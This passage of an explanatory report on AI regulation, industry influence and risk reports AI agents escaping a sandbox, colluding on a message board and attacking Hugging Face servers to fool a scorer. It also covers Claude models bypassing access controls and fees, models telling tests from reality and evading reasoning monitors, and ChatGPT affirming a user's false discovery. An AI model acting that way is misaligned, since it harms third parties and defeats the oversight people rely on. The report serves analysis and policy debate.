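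Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to follow a code of practice that spells out these duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines only in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the largest possible fine would be about $390 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's maximum fine. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only after the company has decided to release it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring to as late as December 2027, but those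 rules are in a different part of the Act.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots. The assessment mostly covers political content, privacy and discrimination, and companies that develop a model only for internal use are exempt from these rules. The rules would therefore do little to stop a dangerous model during training, although China's government has much more power over its developers than Western governments have over theirs.

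### How the industry influences the rules

Developers spend money on both sides of the argument over regulation. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, though that total covers all of its business, not just AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Lobbying totals are a poor measure of opposition to regulation, because Anthropic supports stronger rules on frontier models, including SB 53.

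Election spending is more lopsided. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a light national standard instead of separate state rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Meta also planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Public First Action backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. It grew out of an effort that Carson co-founded, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Its organisers hoped to raise $50–75 million in total. These figures date from February 2026 or earlier, so they don't include final spending on the November elections.

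The side with more money does not always win, as the 99 to 1 vote shows. Access to officials may matter more than money, and it is harder to measure. Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but backed out hours before, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the order he signed 12 days later "scaled-back", but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical. If Lennett is right, the intervention achieved little beyond a short delay.

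Companies also supply the text that legislators start from. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a full plan for federal regulation in the week of the order, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders. OpenAI proposed turning recent and pending state laws into federal ones. This would make some voluntary practices compulsory nationwide, but it also starts the negotiation from rules that large developers have already adapted to.

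### Does general law already cover AI?

Opponents of new rules reply that AI developers already have to obey the same laws as everyone else. The White House's March framework would let states keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection.

General laws can strongly constrain AI developers. Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month in 2023, under data protection rules written before chatbots were common. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public about their products, so a developer that advertises safety measures but neglects them risks legal action. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on such a law. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, and injured people won't have to prove that the company was negligent.

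But most of these laws apply to something a company has sold, said or done with personal data. A model still in testing is not yet on the market, and some of the worst incidents so far have involved such models. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, which fits a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank. But a developer whose model breaks into another company during a test can say it never intended this, and prosecutors might find it hard to show otherwise. The June order directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking, but it doesn't settle whether a careless developer has committed a crime.

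General law also seldom gives officials grounds to intervene while a company is making a bad decision. It mostly works by holding the company liable afterward.

### What a developer can decide alone

In the United States, a developer can start a training run of any size without permission. It can also train a model to do AI research and use that model inside the company to build the next one. California requires large developers to submit a summary of the risks, but state officials cannot approve or reject the project. The developer decides which test results would count as dangerous and how it would respond. It can hire its own auditor and keep training while the auditor works.

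A developer can release a finished model in the United States whenever it likes, unless officials intervene as they did with Fable 5. In Europe, it can do so once it has run the required tests and judged for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable.

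## What harm has commercial AI development already done?

Some decisions that the law leaves to developers have already hurt people. The argument about competition predicts harm that a developer could have foreseen but risked anyway because taking care would have taken more money or time. But companies also hurt people through ordinary mistakes, or because nobody yet knows how to make the technology work as intended. Most of the cases below have much better evidence of what happened than of why.

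### Chatbots, suicides and delusions

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a television character. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. Both families sued. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter and one of the plaintiffs, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical discovery that did not exist. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT told him it was.

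The Raine family alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, citing its memory of earlier conversations, its human-sounding sympathy and its tendency to agree with the user. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, yet the conversations continued, and that OpenAI had earlier told its models not to end such conversations. According to the family, OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. If that is true, competition contributed directly to the harm.

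OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it. Setzer's mother made similar claims about Character.AI's design, but the company agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no court will decide whether her claims are true. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which a lonely or delusional person is likely to have.

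There is better evidence that some companies design chatbots to hold people's attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app tried to delay the user with guilt, a hint of something they would miss, or another tactic. One wellness app never did this, so companion apps can be built without these tactics. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a test of four general models on 368 emotional prompts. The models encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries, and the balance differed between developers.

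In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI staff that the company faced intense competitive pressure and that a newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, The New York Times reported the following month. The company set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is unusually direct evidence of a conflict between safety and growth, although events in October can't explain deaths that had already happened.

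No one knows how many deaths chatbots have caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But many people are suicidal for other reasons. At the world's average suicide rate, roughly 70,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Individual transcripts can show that a chatbot made a situation worse, but to find out whether chatbots raise the suicide rate, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them.

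### Sexualised images on X

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users were already asking Grok's public account to undress real women and children in photographs, and these requests rose sharply after Musk's post. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

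The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, so the real number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. The total also includes pictures of people in swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not check the original photographs or whether the people in them had consented, so the 3 million is not a count of victims. Even so, the lower estimate of 19,000 sexualised images of children would be abuse on a very large scale.

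Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's first official response, after nearly a week of complaints, was to blame users and threaten to suspend them. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Two days later X restricted image creation to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would stop Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that, as of 22 January, people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. xAI sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" when AFP asked about the campaign group's findings.

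Technical failure is a poor explanation for the abuse, because X reduced it quickly once it decided to. The company had also had a warning in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters, according to Stanford HAI. Engagement and subscriptions gave X a financial reason to act slowly, though Musk's dislike of content moderation may have mattered as much. Competition between AI companies is a weaker explanation. Other tools can make such images, but experts on online harassment told the Times that nobody else had spread them so publicly or on such a scale. If pressure from rivals had driven xAI to allow this, more of those rivals should have been doing the same.

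### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal test at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring how well its models could hack, using *agents*, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents, but they escaped from it.

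OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat.

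The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR found that the agents could already produce them. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

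OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and read 956 passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. Sabin's account and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) show that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents.

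- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- **8–13 July:** Agents planned and carried out the attack. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test.
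- **16–17 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **20–21 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents learned to exploit flaws in their environment when their normal tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also examines difficult tasks "without a safe exit" and the patchy use of safeguards in internal tests.

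Horatau (2026), a security engineer, treats this as a familiar kind of failure in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI had let every agent reach a shared piece of software connected to the network, and had no plan for a sandbox failure. This explanation fits the facts well, and the published accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI kept the test running to beat a rival. The decision of 27 June looks more like misjudgement than greed. Competition could still have contributed by leaving staff too little time to follow up on odd behaviour, but only internal records of staffing and deadlines could show that.

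Outsiders were also limited in what they could check. OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information, although METR says its report flags any important redactions. The earlier warnings and OpenAI's handling of them were mostly outside METR's remit, so the evidence about supervision comes largely from OpenAI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find these limits more frightening than the attack.

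### Claude on other people's websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a milder set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around access controls or fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

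In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields on the site blank. Anthropic says it has notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

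Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That is probably right, but it is hard to check because the company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request. Nobody appears to have profited from these actions, and most look like failures to make a persistent model stop at an obstacle. They still fit the idea of an externality, because Anthropic got the benefit of testing Claude on the live internet while website owners who had never agreed to take part bore some of the risk. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

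### Why incident counts don't measure the danger

Two public databases try to count such cases. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in January 2026 using automated monitoring of news reports.

These counts of reports don't measure how risky AI is to use. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the increase to the wider deployment of AI systems. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. If incidents had grown in proportion, they would have risen by about 170%. A 55% rise is therefore compatible with a falling rate of incidents per user, though ChatGPT is only one product and its growth doesn't prove that AI became safer.

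Reporting of AI incidents has also changed, as journalists now write more about AI and people are quicker to suspect it. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and leans towards English-language media and well-known cases, so it misses many incidents elsewhere. Its totals for past years also change as editors add incidents.

An incident can also be almost any size. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is one entry for about 3 million images, and a single false tip to the police could also count as one entry. A company survey in the AI Index gives a slightly better idea of frequency, because it includes firms that had no incidents. The share of firms reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those firms, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

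### The benefits on the other side

AI has also done measurable good. One of the best examples is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

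The Swedish system is specialised medical software, and producing it didn't require a race between frontier developers. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, is more relevant to general models. Across almost 40,000 patient visits, clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

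Chatbots may help with mental health too. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used a purpose-built therapy chatbot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting group. But researchers supervised the conversations and stepped in when needed, which does not normally happen with companion apps.

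These benefits could easily outweigh the harms so far. Nobody can calculate the balance, because there is no common unit for an earlier cancer diagnosis, a sexualised picture of a child and a death that a chatbot may have contributed to. But the argument about competition depends only on whether developers could have avoided the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. Blocking the images on X a week earlier would not have harmed any cancer patients. Other precautions can do harm themselves. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide is safer for its maker to sell, but it may leave some users with nobody to talk to.

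### Warning signs or ordinary product failures?

People who agree on the facts of these cases disagree about what the cases imply for the future. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this view, the same carelessness will do more damage as models become more capable. Horatau's account suggests a more ordinary pattern, in which a company builds a bad system, gets embarrassed and fixes it, as software companies have for decades.

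The Grok images are weak evidence about growing capability, since they resulted from a decision about what to allow. The chatbot cases provide mixed evidence. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80% in its own tests. This supports the view that companies fix their products, although OpenAI made the update after people had died.

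The two views differ most over the agent incidents, and Anthropic's experience gives some support to each. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models.

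By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its view. It concluded that its models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. When researchers re-ran parts of that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The incident therefore involved misalignment as well as a wrongly configured test, and Anthropic's first explanation had understated the model's part in it.

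Anthropic also reconstructed the case as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is encouraging, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another fix, a system that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen. But before the newer models did anything harmful, they generated text stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the test may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Another of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have classified the events as not real based on that reasoning.

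Developers could settle much of this by running the same undisclosed tests on each new model and publishing how often it takes unauthorised actions and how serious they are. If failures became rarer and no more severe over several generations, it would be fair to call them ordinary product failures, but if each fix were followed by a new and more serious kind of failure, Cotra's warning would look right.

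METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers trace the most serious ones back to how the models were trained, according to The Decoder. If the incidents came from unrelated bugs at different companies, engineers could probably fix them one at a time. If investigators instead kept finding that training had rewarded models for succeeding by any available means, the problem would be harder to fix, because that training also helps make the models good at their work.

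## How could commercial competition endanger the whole species?

None of the incidents so far threatened human survival. The argument therefore needs a chain of events that leads from a company cutting corners to an existential catastrophe, one that nobody can undo. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three such outcomes: every human could die; people could survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation; or they could live on, perhaps in comfort, with no meaningful influence over the future and no realistic way to regain it.

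Researchers most often describe four routes to these outcomes. The routes can overlap, and competition increases the danger at a different point in each.

### A misaligned system that nobody understands in time

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them into its code. They train it to predict text, then reward it for completing tasks, and only afterwards find out how it behaves. If the training rewards something slightly different from what the developer intended, such as passing an automatic check instead of doing the work, the model can learn the wrong goal. It behaves well in tests, so the developer gives it tools, access to important systems and less supervision. It then pursues the wrong goal in a situation the tests didn't cover. By then it is capable enough to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or otherwise stop people from correcting it.

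An old argument holds that a very capable model would almost inevitably seize power, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text and do not pursue one goal at all costs. His own worry, which needs fewer assumptions, is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that as they get better at long tasks, some of those behaviours could be both persistent and destructive. A model might, for instance, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction.

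Competition does most of its harm between testing a model and deploying it. Working out why a model misbehaved can take months, and a developer with close rivals may fix the symptom without finding the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good test results are less reliable than they used to be. The same experts judged in February that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving in the relevant areas.

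### Dangerous abilities released too widely

A model that follows instructions perfectly can still cause a catastrophe if a malicious person gives the instructions. Suppose a developer builds a model that could help someone without specialist training make a dangerous virus, then releases it with weak safeguards or publishes the weights, which lets anyone remove them. For a catastrophe to follow, someone with a motive would still have to obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and spread a pathogen that doctors can't contain. According to the International AI Safety Report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

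Competition discourages developers from delaying the release of a dangerous model. A developer that withholds the model loses sales, and if a rival is three months behind, withholding it may delay the danger by only three months.

A short delay can still help a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos model found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to the model. Defenders now struggle to patch flaws fast enough. An attacker with an equally good model needs only a few unpatched flaws, so the defenders' head start matters, and competition shortens it. Disease is a more plausible cause of extinction than hacking, though, because a pathogen multiplies without further help.

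### AI research that people can no longer check

AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. If it designs and trains its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, the speed of progress could depend mostly on computing power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

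Suppose that building a model takes 80 days and checking it takes 20. A developer that halves the checking finishes 10% sooner. If AI cuts the building to 5 days, while people still need 20 days to check the result, halving the checking saves 40% of the time. The faster AI gets at everything else, the bigger the lead a developer can gain over its competitors by checking less, or by handing the checking to AI as well.

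Anthropic has run into a mild version of this. Its engineers now produce code so quickly with Claude's help that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but the reviewer would have missed the rest, and it may overlook the same kinds of mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

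Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. It also thinks that well-aligned models might find safety methods people have missed, or halt development if they found none. People might be unable to tell which was happening.

### Organisations that keep humans in charge lose out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without an attack or sudden takeover. Businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what people want. Once AI can do the work better and more cheaply, both need people less. A bank that has a person approve every loan loses customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A state funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to its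 citizens, and those companies can lobby against protections for human jobs. People might still be able to vote but have little influence over what their government does.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares commercial competition to evolution. AI systems differ, and businesses copy the successful ones and drop the rest. This favors systems that are good at spreading, which could include systems that deceive their users or are hard to switch off. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people do the selecting and can select for obedience, as dog breeders have long done. But competition can limit their choice, just as a breeder who needs the fastest dog to stay in business is less free to choose the gentlest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) similarly argues that a company that declines to hand work to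 AI may lose to one that does so.

Everyone who uses AI takes part in this competition, so a careful developer, or even an agreement among all developers, would not end it. But the competition does leave people more time to react. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can take back decisions they have handed over, as long as they keep the right to do so and have another way to make those decisions.

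### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

Faster progress leaves less time to notice mistakes on any of these routes. The most dramatic recent figure comes from OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, expressed as a number of equally likely options, used to shrink by about 2% a year and now shrinks by about 14%.

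This does not mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast, because the earlier period was unusually slow for pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training made the finished models much better. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied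 two years of ordinary human research all at once. This explanation fits the long flat stretch well, so the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

METR had more evidence from Anthropic, where its team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. One may have been reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*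 (2026) identifies these models as the driver of an earlier acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers, so competition also limits what outsiders can check.

Anthropic's own figures show how a large speed-up in one part of the work can produce a smaller one overall. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In March, the median member of its research teams guessed that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. METR's estimate for the models themselves is only twofold. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates productivity, because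 it counts lines of code and not their quality. The staff guesses also deserve caution, since METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample.

People also still contribute much of the judgement. Anthropic picked out moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

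Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its pace.

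Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend partly on whether AI progress has dramatically accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a personal post by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### How much of the danger competition adds

Even if one of these routes leads to catastrophe, competition may not be the cause. Competition's *attributable risk* is the chance of catastrophe if developers race minus the chance if they build the same technology carefully and in coordination. Epidemiologists do the same subtraction when they compare smokers with non-smokers.

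The result depends heavily on how hard it is to align very capable AI, which nobody knows. The chances of catastrophe in this table are invented.

| How hard alignment is | Racing | Careful and coordinated | Added by competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Hard, but solvable with time | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Extremely hard | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | 53% | 32% | 21 points |

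Competition makes the most difference when alignment is solvable but the solution takes time to find. Racing developers will probably succeed anyway if alignment is easy, and even a careful monopoly will probably fail if it is extremely hard. The middle case contributes almost 80% of the 21 points. Gan's race model, in which a common rule cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, assumes this case.

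People who disagree widely about the total risk can therefore have fairly close estimates of how much competition adds to it. Suppose an optimist is 90% sure that alignment is easy and gives the middle case 8% and the worst case 2%. The optimist's total risk under racing is about 10%, of which competition adds 7 points. A pessimist who is 90% sure of the worst case and gives the middle case 8% gets a total of about 90%, of which competition adds only 13 points. The pessimist has a strong reason to oppose building the technology at all, because on this view even a well-coordinated project would probably end in catastrophe.

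### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because businesses have to reorganise and people have to learn which tasks they can trust AI with. So a sudden advance in a laboratory would not immediately give AI much more power over the world.

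Slow adoption also filters out bad systems. A hospital or power company would not put AI in charge of something important until it had worked reliably in less important jobs, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail in those jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a system without being cleverer than it. People can restrict its access, monitor it, require approval for risky actions and install cut-offs that work without its cooperation.

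Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to misuse. A model that drafts a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and what it links to. They would therefore put most defences where AI is used, and are wary of concentrating powerful models in a few hands. They see races to the bottom as an old problem that regulators can handle one industry at a time. Self-driving cars fit this view quite well, since California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its more careful rival Waymo expanded.

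Some evidence from 2026 supports them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with the length of task that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Anthropic also accepts part of the argument, writing that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

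But AI developers are the first to use their own systems, and they adopt AI very quickly. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. A catastrophe that came about through AI research would not have to wait for hospitals or power companies to adopt AI. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a gradual loss of human influence, because that scenario doesn't assume fast adoption.

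The Hugging Face attack offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI had some of the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and its agents still escaped. But the failures were ordinary, and OpenAI could have prevented them with well-known methods, so control at the point of use may well be possible. The concern about competition is that companies in a hurry may not pay for such control. *AI as Normal Technology* relies mainly on regulators to address this concern, but they have little say over what developers do internally.

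### The steps nobody has shown

Someone can expect AI disasters and still doubt that any of them would end the species. People live all over the world, some in very isolated places, and they adapt. In a 2025 RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that causing extinction by any of these means would be extremely difficult, but they could not rule it out.

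Sienicki and Sienicki take the risk seriously but put the burden of proof on those who assert it. On their account, a hazard must have serious real-world effects, the effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, the result must be a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left must fail, and the loss must be permanent. Each of these six steps needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence would be 1.6%.

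That figure is less reassuring than it looks. The steps share causes, so a system able to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next. If each of the six steps had a 90% chance, the whole sequence would have a 53% chance. There are also several routes, and closing one leaves the others open. Permanent disempowerment can skip most of the six steps because it needs no disaster. Proponents add that nobody could demonstrate the final steps without causing the catastrophe. This is true, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, because the same would be true of an imaginary danger. Researchers can at least test the earlier steps, for instance by measuring how often people detect and stop a model that is trying to evade them.

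The agent incidents of 2026 are evidence about those earlier steps, but they provide very little evidence about whether people could recover from a disaster for civilisation, because none of them came close to one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

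## Are developers ignoring experts' warnings?

People who say that AI developers ignore expert warnings can mean several things. A warning may never reach anyone with the power to act on it. Executives may say the danger is real but change nothing. They may weigh the warning and decide to go ahead anyway. Or they may make some changes, but fewer than the danger calls for.

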